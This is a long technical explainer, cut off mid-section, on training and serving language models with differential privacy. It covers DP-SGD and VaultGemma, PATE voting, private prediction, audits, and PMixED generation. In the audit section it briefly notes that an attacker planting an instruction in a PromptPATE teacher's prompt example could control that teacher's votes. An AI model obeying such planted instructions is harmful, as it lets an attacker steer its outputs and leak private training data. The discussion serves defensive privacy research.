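A company that trains its model with differential privacy can show a regulator a mathematical proof of privacy as well as a list of failed attacks. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a publicly downloadable language model with 1 billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy. The proof covers only short stretches of text, which is less than many people would expect from the word "private", and the model is much weaker than ordinary models of its size.

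### How private training works

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's loss on that example fastest. Each step of ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in that direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary training doesn't limit how far that example moves the model.

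*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which is now the standard method. Each training step has five parts.

1. The developer draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance q of being in it.
2. They compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. They clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length.
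4. They add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. They divide the result by the batch size and update the parameters.

If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. After clipping, no example can shift the sum by more than C, so noise of about that size can hide whether any one example was included. Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise only once, to the finished parameters, but nobody knows precisely how much one example affects them, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

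Random batches also hide records. If a record has a 1% chance of being in each batch, about 99% of the steps don't use it, and an attacker doesn't know which ones do. The privacy loss of each step shrinks roughly in proportion to this probability, q.

The developer then has to account for the privacy loss of all the steps together. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding up the losses would give an ε in the hundreds. The best general theorem of the time gave 9.34, and their method, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail, gave 1.26. Under this accounting, ε grows with roughly the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long roughly doubles it.

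### Why the number of queries doesn't matter

The privacy accounting assumes an attacker who sees the noisy update at every step. The finished parameters depend on the data only through those updates, so by the post-processing property, Google could publish VaultGemma's parameters or answer any number of queries without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the settings that strongly affected book extraction, such as visible probabilities, adjustable temperature and beam search. Private prediction, the alternative approach, has to limit the number of answers.

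VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its original training data. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on patient letters without adding noise, the guarantee would still cover the original data but not the letters.

### Building VaultGemma

*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes how Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an earlier open model. The team split the tokens into sequences of 1,024. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences.

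The batches had to be this large because the noise affects every parameter. Noise with standard deviation 0.61 × C on each of a billion parameters forms a vector about 19,000 × C long. If each gradient is clipped to C, the gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences have a sum at most 1,000 × C long, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum. With 518,000 sequences, the sum could be up to 27 times as long as the noise. These ratios are only a rough guide, because real gradients partly cancel out and noise averages out over many steps. Private training favours small models because every extra parameter adds noise.

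McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this effect on models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε. VaultGemma's developers chose its batch size and number of steps using an improved version of these calculations, which predicted the final loss to within 1%.

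Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the main experiments by Hayes and colleagues. Computing a separate gradient for each example also takes more memory and time than ordinary training.

Randomly sampled batches vary in size, which is awkward for hardware designed for fixed-size batches. The team padded small batches with blanks and would have cut down any that were too large. The chips had room for 524,288 sequences per step, almost nine standard deviations above the average, so a batch would almost never have been too large. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), many other developers shuffle their data and take it in fixed-size batches, but report the ε for random sampling. Shuffling can give a weaker guarantee,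 so the ε they report may be too low.

At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Earlier models trained this way had at most hundreds of millions of parameters. No model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been trained this way since. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page listed no post about a successor as of October 2026.

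### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2.0 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. As the first section showed, ε = 2 alone would allow an attacker who starts from even odds to be right about membership 88% of the time. The published training settings imply a much lower limit. Treating the data as 12.7 billion sequences gives a q of about 1 in 24,500, and a standard inequality then limits the attacker's advantage over T steps to

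√(T × q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 2) ≈ 0.033.

An attacker starting from even odds would therefore be right at most 52% of the time, even after seeing every update. The bound from ε is much more pessimistic because it must also hold for outcomes with probabilities as low as about one in ten billion.

The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when up to 10% of the text was allowed to differ, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. The true rate for such prompts is therefore probably below about three in a million. The test provides little evidence about determined attackers or about facts that the model could state in other words, so the proof is better evidence than the test for anything inside a single sequence.

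The protection is weaker for information that appears in several sequences. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. This is how the model learns that Paris is the capital of France, but it can learn a rumour about a private person the same way if fifty websites have repeated it.

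The team also deliberately repeated documents from its better sources, up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate record. For a page that fits in one sequence, the simple bound for seven copies is ε = 14, with δ rising to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which guarantees practically nothing. The calculation from the training settings gives a tighter limit. Seven copies give an advantage of at most 7 × 0.033 = 0.23, so the attacker would be right at most 62% of the time. But a 10,000-token document takes up about ten sequences, and seven copies take up about seventy, so neither calculation gives a useful limit for it.

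A developer can choose a larger privacy unit, such as a whole document or everything one person wrote. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting whole users would be better wherever the data clearly belongs to particular users, as in training on people's phones. Most web text isn't labeled by user. Protecting whole users is harder, because the developer has to clip a person's entire contribution to length C, whether the person wrote one message or a thousand. Protecting everything a person wrote still wouldn't protect them from what other people write about them.

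The privacy proof does not cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google reused the tokenizer from its earlier models, whose vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces it had chosen without differential privacy. A string has to be fairly common to get its own entry, so one person's letter is very unlikely to have affected the vocabulary. Still, the guarantee holds only if one treats the vocabulary as public.

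### The cost in quality

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-C (harder school science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
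| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. That is roughly fair, although GPT-2 did better on three of the six tests. Most ARC questions have four options, so VaultGemma's score of 26.45 on the harder ARC set is barely above guessing. GPT-2's score on that set is higher than Gemma 3's, which is odd and may be a mistake. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data, so part of the gap between it and VaultGemma is not due to privacy.

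The biggest relative loss was in general knowledge. DP-SGD limits the influence of every sequence in the same way, whether it contains someone's diagnosis or the date of a minor battle, so any fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to learn.

Language models often make something up when they haven't learned a fact. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked for the text. Another language model split their answers into single claims and checked them against the real articles. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has more than twice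 as many parameters, did about as well as Gemma 3.

GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, practically the same as VaultGemma. Those Wikipedia articles all date from after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's. In a separate experiment, the automatic checker often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim, but the human ratings also favoured the ordinary model over a privately fine-tuned one.

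Ramesh and colleagues attribute the falsehoods partly to noise that spreads the model's probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts about fictional places, passing over the data 15 times. At ε = 30, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts. These thresholds don't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts despite a stricter ε, presumably because its batches were much larger. The experiment is a better guide to training with little data.

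### What the proofs leave open

Ertan and van Dijk proved that DP-SGD can't have both very little noise and strong privacy. They considered a single pass over shuffled data in M steps, and showed that unless

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M),

some attacker can do much better than guessing. One pass over VaultGemma's data took about 25,000 steps, for which the minimum is 0.22. Below it, an attacker who started from even odds could be right about 73% of the time. Random sampling has a similar limit, up to a constant factor.

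VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is well above this minimum, so the result doesn't undermine its guarantee. It matters more for developers who can't train with huge batches. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the minimum made models considerably less accurate. They attribute this loss to the definition of the attacker, who sees every noisy update, rather than to the algorithm. Someone who only queries a chatbot sees far less than this attacker does.

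Errors in the software are another risk. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that the last part of each step, the division by the batch size, can leak information about the training set. Suppose the set has either 1,000 or 1,001 records, depending on whether one person took part, and the program divides by the expected batch size, which grows with the number of records. The noise in the update is then 0.1% smaller when the person is present. With a million parameters, an attacker has a million samples of that noise and can measure its size to within about 0.07%, so the difference starts to become detectable. The usual proofs leave out the division, so they don't cover this leak.

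Wang and colleagues tested the software of four published methods on small image collections. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows, including three built on Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. They did not test VaultGemma, but this particular leak shouldn't arise there, because its accounting compares a run that includes a sequence with one where that sequence is blank, which keeps the number of records the same. Outsiders can't rerun the training, so they still have to trust that Google's code does what the report describes.

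### A public base with private fine-tuning

Most of what VaultGemma learned under noise, such as grammar and common knowledge, was never secret. A developer can instead train a model on public text in the ordinary way and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the records that need protection. The base model has already learned the language, and the developer can adjust a small set of added parameters, which reduces the memory and computation required. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk by Google engineers, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) recommend the approach to companies that want to protect a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

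Ramesh and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. The noise didn't damage what the model already knew, which is an advantage over private training from scratch, but the model learned little from the new articles.

| Share of claims that were correct | AI topics | Science topics |
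|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning at ε = 8, already a weak guarantee, did not increase the model's knowledge of the AI topics. The researchers wanted the model to learn specific facts. Private fine-tuning should work better for teaching a style or a task, such as summarising letters in a hospital's usual format, because the model can then learn the same pattern from every record.

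The main objection is that public data can be sensitive too. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini made it in a 2022 position paper, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. A web crawl can pick up a home address posted by an angry former partner, or a medical question someone asked on a forum under their real name. The VaultGemma Team adds that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the base model has already memorised, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. The risk is greatest when anyone can download the model, as the extraction of a whole novel from Llama 3.1 70B showed.

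A developer can avoid the problem by fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP-SGD, so that both the base model's training data and the new records have a privacy guarantee. Google's download page, *vaultgemma 1b*, suggests this for health and financial data. However, VaultGemma is only about as capable as GPT-2 and can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, which is shorter than many medical letters with their attachments.

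A hospital that mainly wants to protect its own patients would probably do better to fine-tune a stronger public model with differential privacy. The noise added during fine-tuning wouldn't protect patients whose details are already online, but they would be no worse off.

With either base, the hospital's small dataset is the harder problem. On average, each sequence appeared in only about four of VaultGemma's 100,000 batches. If the hospital has 5,000 letters and uses batches of 500, each letter appears in one batch out of ten. For the same ε, the hospital would need much more noise or far fewer steps, and its small batches would do much less to offset that noise.

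## Answering by noisy vote: PATE and the limit on the number of queries

VaultGemma is weaker than ordinary models partly because its guarantee holds even against someone who has the parameters. In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) proposed an alternative called private prediction, which protects only the answers. Under their definition, the whole exchange of questions and answers must be differentially private with respect to the training data, even if each question depends on earlier answers. They had in mind services that people already use only through an interface, such as credit ratings.

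The best-known system of this kind is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*.

### How the vote works

Suppose a hospital group has photographs of moles from 50,000 patients, each labelled benign or malignant, and wants to offer other clinics a second opinion. With PATE, it would do this in four steps.

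1. It splits the patients into 250 separate groups of 200.
2. It trains one ordinary model, a "teacher", on each group.
3. When a clinic sends a new photograph, every teacher votes for a label.
4. The hospital counts the votes, adds random noise to each count and returns only the label with the highest noisy count.

Each patient's data went to a single teacher, so changing one patient's record can affect that teacher but not the other 249. However much that teacher changes, at most one vote count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, and noise much larger than 1 hides the difference.

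This argument doesn't depend on how the teachers learn, so they can be decision trees or neural networks, and training them doesn't require clipping gradients as DP-SGD does. Unlike VaultGemma's guarantee, PATE's also covers everything a patient contributed, as long as it all went to the same teacher.

The first version of PATE drew its noise from the Laplace distribution. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to the normal distribution, which produces extreme values less often and so overturns fewer clear votes. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a wider family of noise shapes and found the normal distribution close to the best for this purpose.

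### What each answer costs

Because simply adding up the ε of each answer overstates the total, PATE's developers use Rényi differential privacy instead. It measures how far apart two output distributions P and Q are, where P and Q come from datasets that differ in one record:

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( average over Q of (P(x)/Q(x))^α ) / (α − 1)

The analyst may choose any α above 1. A larger α gives more weight to the rare outputs that point most clearly to one dataset. For a fixed α, the privacy losses from successive answers add up.

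With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the cost of one answer is at most α times the squared distance between the two sets of vote counts, divided by 2σ². One record moves two counts by 1 each, so the squared distance is 2 and the cost is α/σ². After T answers, the total converts to ordinary differential privacy as

ε = T × α/σ² + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1).

This holds for every α, so the analyst picks the one that gives the smallest ε. Suppose σ is 40 and δ is 10⁻⁵. For 100 answers the best α is about 14.6, and ε is 0.91 + 0.85 = 1.76. With the best α each time, the formula becomes ε = T/σ² + 2√(T × ln(1/δ))/σ, which gives these values:

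| Answers released | ε | Highest share of correct guesses about membership, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 96% |

Simple addition would have given ε = 17 for 100 answers. The values in the last column are calculated from the exact shape of the noise and are much lower than ε alone would allow (99.8% at ε = 6), as they were for VaultGemma. But little protection is left after 10,000 answers, which a public service could give in a morning. The hospital would have to set a budget and stop answering when the budget ran out.

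### Why agreement makes answers cheaper

The table assumes the worst case for every vote. If all 250 teachers say "benign", the noise overturns the result about once in 200,000 times. If one patient's record makes one teacher switch to "malignant", that probability rises by less than one in a million, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the patient. If the teachers split 126 to 124 for "benign", the same switch makes a tie, and the probability of answering "benign" falls from 51.4% to 50%.

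PATE's privacy analysis therefore bounds the privacy loss from each answer according to its margin. It first bounds the probability that the noise changes the winner, and the bound on the privacy loss shrinks towards zero with that probability bound. If the probability bound isn't small enough to help, the analysis uses the full α/σ².

Papernot, Song and colleagues also let the system decline to answer. In their test on handwritten digits, with 250 teachers, the system first added noise with a standard deviation of 150 to the highest count and answered only if the result reached 200. One record can change the highest count by at most 1, so the check adds α/45,000 to the privacy loss, about a twenty-eighth of what a worst-case answer adds. With so much noise the check is crude, passing about 63% of unanimous votes and 31% of even splits between two labels. But it is more likely to remove questions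 that would add a lot to the privacy loss than ones that would add little, and the answers that remain are more likely to be right.

They used the released answers to train another model and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained without privacy:

| Task | Answers released | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
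| House numbers in street photographs | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income from census data | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The worst-case formula would give an ε of about 3 for the digits and 12 for the house numbers, even without counting the checks. The symbols were the hardest test, because about 10% of the images had wrong labels. The 65 million images were enough for 5,000 teachers, and with so many votes the researchers could add much more noise.

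These lower values of ε depend on how the teachers voted, and the votes depend on private data, so publishing ε also leaks a little private information. To limit this leak, the researchers add noise to ε, which raises it by less than half.

Refusal is a drawback for a clinic that wants an opinion on a strange-looking mole. Teachers disagree most about unusual cases, so the service would tend to refuse the questions where a second opinion would help most.

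### A student that can answer without limit

The teachers are trained without any privacy protection, so the guarantee would not hold if someone stole them. The original PATE design avoids both this risk and the query limit by using the teachers only to train a "student" model.

The student learns from public photographs that have no labels. The teachers label some of them by noisy vote, and then the hospital stops using the teachers and keeps them private. The student is trained on only public images and noisy labels, so, as with VaultGemma, neither further queries to the student nor publication of its parameters can raise ε.

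The privacy guarantee is stronger when the student needs fewer labels. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues had the student first learn from unlabelled images what handwritten digits look like, so that it needed labels mainly to tell the digits apart. With 100 noisy labels it reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04. Without accounting for the smaller privacy loss when teachers agree, ε would have been 5.80. In the 2018 version, the teachers could also skip questions on which the student was already confident and agreed with them. That brought ε down to 0.84 for the printed symbols, at 73.2% accuracy.

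The method needs public data that resembles the private data. In the experiments on digits, house numbers and census records, half of the test set served as the public data, which is the most favourable case. A hospital could probably find public photographs of common moles, but it might find none of a rare disease.

Developers still use PATE's design. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) describes a system that uses the teachers' votes to train a generator of artificial data tables and stops training when ε reaches a preset value.

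### Why more answers need more data

If the hospital answers questions directly, without a student, it can answer more of them by collecting data from more patients. The data required grows with the square root of the number of queries. Because ε depends on T/σ², answering 100 times as many questions at the same ε requires 10 times as much noise. To keep the votes equally clear, the hospital then needs 10 times as many teachers, each still with 200 patients, which raises the total from 50,000 patients to 500,000.

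Dwork and Feldman studied private prediction for a single query and found that it can succeed with far less data than private training. Suppose a drug helps everyone whose blood pressure is above some cut-off, and a researcher wants to learn the cut-off from patient data. Without privacy, a few examples are enough. Training a private model means publishing a cut-off, which must lie among the patients' readings. The finer the blood pressure scale, the more data it takes to choose a cut-off that doesn't depend too much on any one patient. On a continuous scale, private training is impossible with any amount of data.

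A single prediction only requires deciding which side of the cut-off one new patient falls on. Dwork and Feldman's method starts with a 50% probability of "yes". It then takes the patients with lower readings in order, and each one moves the probability up or down by a factor of about e^ε, within fixed limits such as 10% and 90%. No single patient can change the final probability by much more than that factor. By their formula, about 3,600 patients are enough for an expected error of at most 11% at ε = 0.1, however fine the scale of the readings.

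That figure assumes that all the patients' labels are correct. When some labels are wrong, Dwork and Feldman's general method needs data in proportion to 1/(ε × error³). *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) reduces this to 1/error² + 1/(ε × error), which is close to the theoretical minimum. If ε and the tolerated error are both 0.1, the two expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants.

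### Learning from the queries

Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that a service without a student can't answer unlimited questions from its training data alone unless private training would also have worked with that amount of data. This is because someone could keep asking until the answers revealed the whole rule, and publishing that rule would cause no further privacy loss. Private training is impossible for the cut-off on a continuous scale, so such a service is too.

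They get around the query limit by using the questions as new data. The questions arrive without labels, but the service labels them by voting. It works in rounds.

1. It splits its labelled examples into chunks and trains one model on each.
2. It answers questions by noisy majority vote, and pays a significant privacy cost only when the vote is close.
3. At the end of the round, it corrects the answers so that a single rule could have produced them all.
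4. It uses the corrected questions and answers as the training set for the next round.

This works because the number of questions the service can answer grows with the square of the number of models. Ignoring constants, suppose each model needs 50 examples. With 5,000 examples, the service has 100 models and can answer 10,000 questions. Those answers provide enough examples for 200 models in the next round, which can answer 40,000 questions. If the service starts with only 2,000 examples, it has 40 models and can answer 1,600 questions, so the data shrinks each round until the process stops. The initial number of examples has to exceed roughly the square of the number each model needs, which here is 2,500.

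Each question now affects later answers, so the questions need protection too. The guarantee limits how much one user's question can affect what other users see, but the operator still reads every question. The correction step has no fast general method, although there is one for simple families such as cut-offs.

The privacy guarantee holds no matter how hostile the questions are, but the accuracy guarantee assumes that they come from the same population as the training data. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, warns that a few questions from outside that population might ruin the service for all later users. For example, someone who sent the mole service many unrelated pictures could fill the next round's training set with them.

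Stemmer showed that a modified version still works if a known share of the questions is genuine. It needs about 1/(error × genuine share) times as much data. With a tolerated error of 10%, this is 20 times as much if half the questions are genuine and 1,000 times as much if 1% are. For some simple families of rules, the amount of extra data grows much more slowly. Naor and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by learning from fresh unlabelled samples that the operator collects, instead of from the questions.

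*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) removes the assumption about where the questions come from. When a vote is close, its method answers at random and then makes every model agree with that answer. About half of these guesses eliminate at least half of the remaining possible answer patterns, so the models soon agree on all remaining questions. The data needed then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of questions.

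For most families of rules, Yan's proof requires the attacker to fix all the questions in advance. It covers attackers who adapt each question to earlier answers only when the rules separate two groups with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The amount of data required also grows faster with the complexity of the rules than it does under the square-root bound. For a family that can label 10 points in every possible way, Yan's bound is better than the square-root bound only after about 10¹⁶ questions, ignoring constants.

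*Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) shows that releasing only predictions also has an advantage over publishing a model when the system learns from examples that arrive one at a time. If the system publishes its current rule at every step, its mistakes must keep increasing with the length of the stream for at least some streams, whereas if it releases only predictions, the number of mistakes has a limit that doesn't depend on the length. That limit is extremely large for all but the simplest rules, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

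### Private training compared with private prediction

Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) compared the two approaches experimentally in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* and found that private training was often better even when users saw only the predictions. They trained simple models on handwritten digits at ε = 1. With δ = 0, voting was the most accurate method for small numbers of queries, but private training overtook it at about 80 queries. With δ = 10⁻⁵, private training was at least as good for any number of queries.

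On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting after about five queries at ε = 1. Voting was more accurate only with few queries and a large ε. At ε = 5, even the better private model was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one, which scored 86.6%.

They suspected that crude accounting explained much of this, since their voting method counted no less privacy loss when the votes agreed. PATE with a student had done better on the digits, with 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04 against 97% for DP-SGD at ε = 8, although the student also had public images to learn from. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review, cites another study in which PATE did better than DP-SGD at the same privacy budget.

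*Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the gap with Ind-KNN, a method that has no teachers. It compares each question with the private records, and the similar ones vote on the answer. Every record has its own privacy budget, which shrinks only when the record votes, and the system retires the record when its budget runs out. A common question finds many similar records, so each uses very little of its budget. Records of unusual people use more per question, so they would probably be retired first, and the service would get worse for people like them.

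On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, Ind-KNN was more accurate than private training for up to about 2,000 queries. To reach 96.0% accuracy on 2,000 queries, private training needed an ε of 1.5, Ind-KNN needed 2.0 and an earlier nearest-neighbour method needed 4.1. These accuracies are far higher than in 2020 partly because all the methods started from image features learned by a public model.

The order of the two methods reverses if someone asks for a deletion or a correction after every 100 queries. A private model then needs retraining 20 times, which raises its ε from 1.5 to 6.2. Ind-KNN stays at 2.0 because the operator can just remove the record from the database. For a hospital whose patients may withdraw their data under the GDPR, this difference could matter more than accuracy at a fixed ε.

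*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) replaces differential privacy with a weaker guarantee, which limits how well an attacker can guess data drawn at random from a known population but does not cover the worst case. The amount of noise depends on how much the model's predictions vary with the training data, which is often very little.

### What an audit found

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage. An audit attacks the system and gives a lower limit. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, audited four systems:

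- PATE
- CaPC, in which several organisations each train a teacher on their own data
- PromptPATE, in which each teacher is a language model with one private example in its prompt
- Private-kNN, the earlier nearest-neighbour method

The researchers compared each system's answers with and without one record. The weakest attacker could add a mislabelled record but saw only answers to ordinary questions. A second could choose the questions but not the record, and a third could choose both. Detecting such small differences took about 100 million trials per question, so they simulated most of the teachers' votes instead of retraining the teachers for each trial.

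Leakage was much higher when the attacker chose the questions, and highest when the attacker asked a single question over and over. In the mole example, an attacker who knows that one patient's record turns a 126–124 vote on a photograph into a tie could ask about that photograph 1,000 times and count the answers. Starting from even odds, this attacker would correctly guess whether the patient's record was in the training data 67% of the time, close to the 71% limit in the table. Asking 1,000 times about a photograph on which all the teachers agree would reveal almost nothing.

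Leakage also rose with how easily one record could change a teacher's vote. PATE leaked least because it assigns records to teachers at random, so an attacker can't be sure which teacher a record will affect or how. The mislabelled record leaked more in PATE than an ordinary one. PromptPATE leaked almost as much as the vote counts allowed, because each teacher depends on one example and always answers a given question the same way. An attacker who planted an instruction in that example could control the teacher's vote on every question, so PromptPATE leaked significantly even through ordinary questions. PATE's leakage through ordinary questions was negligible, which is reassuring because a PATE student learns from such questions, though the researchers note that stronger poisoning attacks may exist.

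The audit also showed that existing accounting overestimates privacy loss. The standard α/σ² bound covers releasing all the noisy counts, although users see only the winner. For the 126–124 vote, the true privacy loss is roughly 64% of that bound. Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact loss for given votes and found it well below even PATE's discounted bounds. A proof would need this calculation for every possible vote, and nobody has yet found a practical way to do that, so a service can't report the lower figure.

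Privacy accounting can also be wrong. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) examined PATE-GAN, an earlier PATE-based generator of artificial data. PATE-GAN's published privacy analysis differs from PATE's by a factor of 2 and uses a noise setting where PATE uses its inverse. Two implementations by the original researchers are also inconsistent with each other.

A service can protect against the repeated question by storing its first answer and returning it every time, which uses no more of the privacy budget than answering once. An attacker could get round this by changing a few pixels of the photograph, so the service still has to count every new version against its budget.

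## Generating private text one token at a time

The mole service in the last section returned one label per photograph. If the hospital group wanted a service that writes letters, every token would be a separate release. A 500-word letter has about 670 tokens. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the worst-case accounting for noisy voting would give an ε of about 4.8 for one letter, compared with 0.17 for one label.

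The service also adds each token to the prompt before predicting the next one, so every query after the first depends on earlier answers, and the privacy proof has to account for this. Unlike a photograph, which has one right label, a sentence usually has many good continuations, so models that would generate similar text can still predict different next words and split the vote.

### Mixing with a public model

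Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, proposed a system called PMixED, which works in four steps.

1. The developer divides the private text into separate parts, 80 in the main experiments, and fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each part.
2. For each new token, the service picks a few copies at random, each with a probability of 3%.
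3. It mixes each chosen copy's next-token probabilities with the public model's. The private copy gets as much weight as possible, as long as the mixture stays within a fixed Rényi divergence of the public probabilities.
4. It averages the mixtures and draws a token at random from the result.

PMixED adds no noise because drawing the token at random already hides small differences in the probabilities. About 9% of the time, the service picks no private copy, and the public model alone generates the token. As with PATE, the guarantee covers everything one person wrote if the developer puts it all in the same part of the training data.

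The developer fixes the number of tokens in advance and divides the privacy budget equally among them. A longer output leaves less for each token, so the mixtures have to stay closer to the public model. Suppose the public model gives the word "malignant" a probability of 20% and all the private copies give it 60%. The service uses all 80 copies for every token, with a total Rényi budget of 1 at α = 2. That is a loose budget, equivalent to an ε of about 12.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. PMixED's formulas then give these values:

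| Tokens the budget must cover | Weight of the private copies | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 55% |
| 100 | 40% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 21.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | 20.6% |

For long outputs, the weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the service answers almost exactly as the public model would.

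Using only a few random copies per token slows this decline, much as random batches reduce the privacy loss in DP-SGD. Flemings and colleagues tested PMixed with GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. The public model scored 38.63 and an ordinary fine-tuned model 25.11. With ε = 8 and a budget for 1,024 tokens, PMixed scored 31.95, about half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. It beat private training with DP-SGD by one point, even though DP-SGD protected only single records.

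Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens worsened the result by another 1.6 points. All users share that limit, which is only about 6,000 words, and the service has to stop when they reach it. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor that screens queries and uses less of the privacy budget on suitable ones, so its total privacy loss depends on what users ask.

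### Keeping the votes together

Noisy voting can also generate text if the teachers' votes don't split. Suppose ten words are equally good as the next word, and 100 teachers each draw one at random. Each word gets about ten votes, and the noise determines the winner. Making the teachers less varied would concentrate the votes but distort the text.

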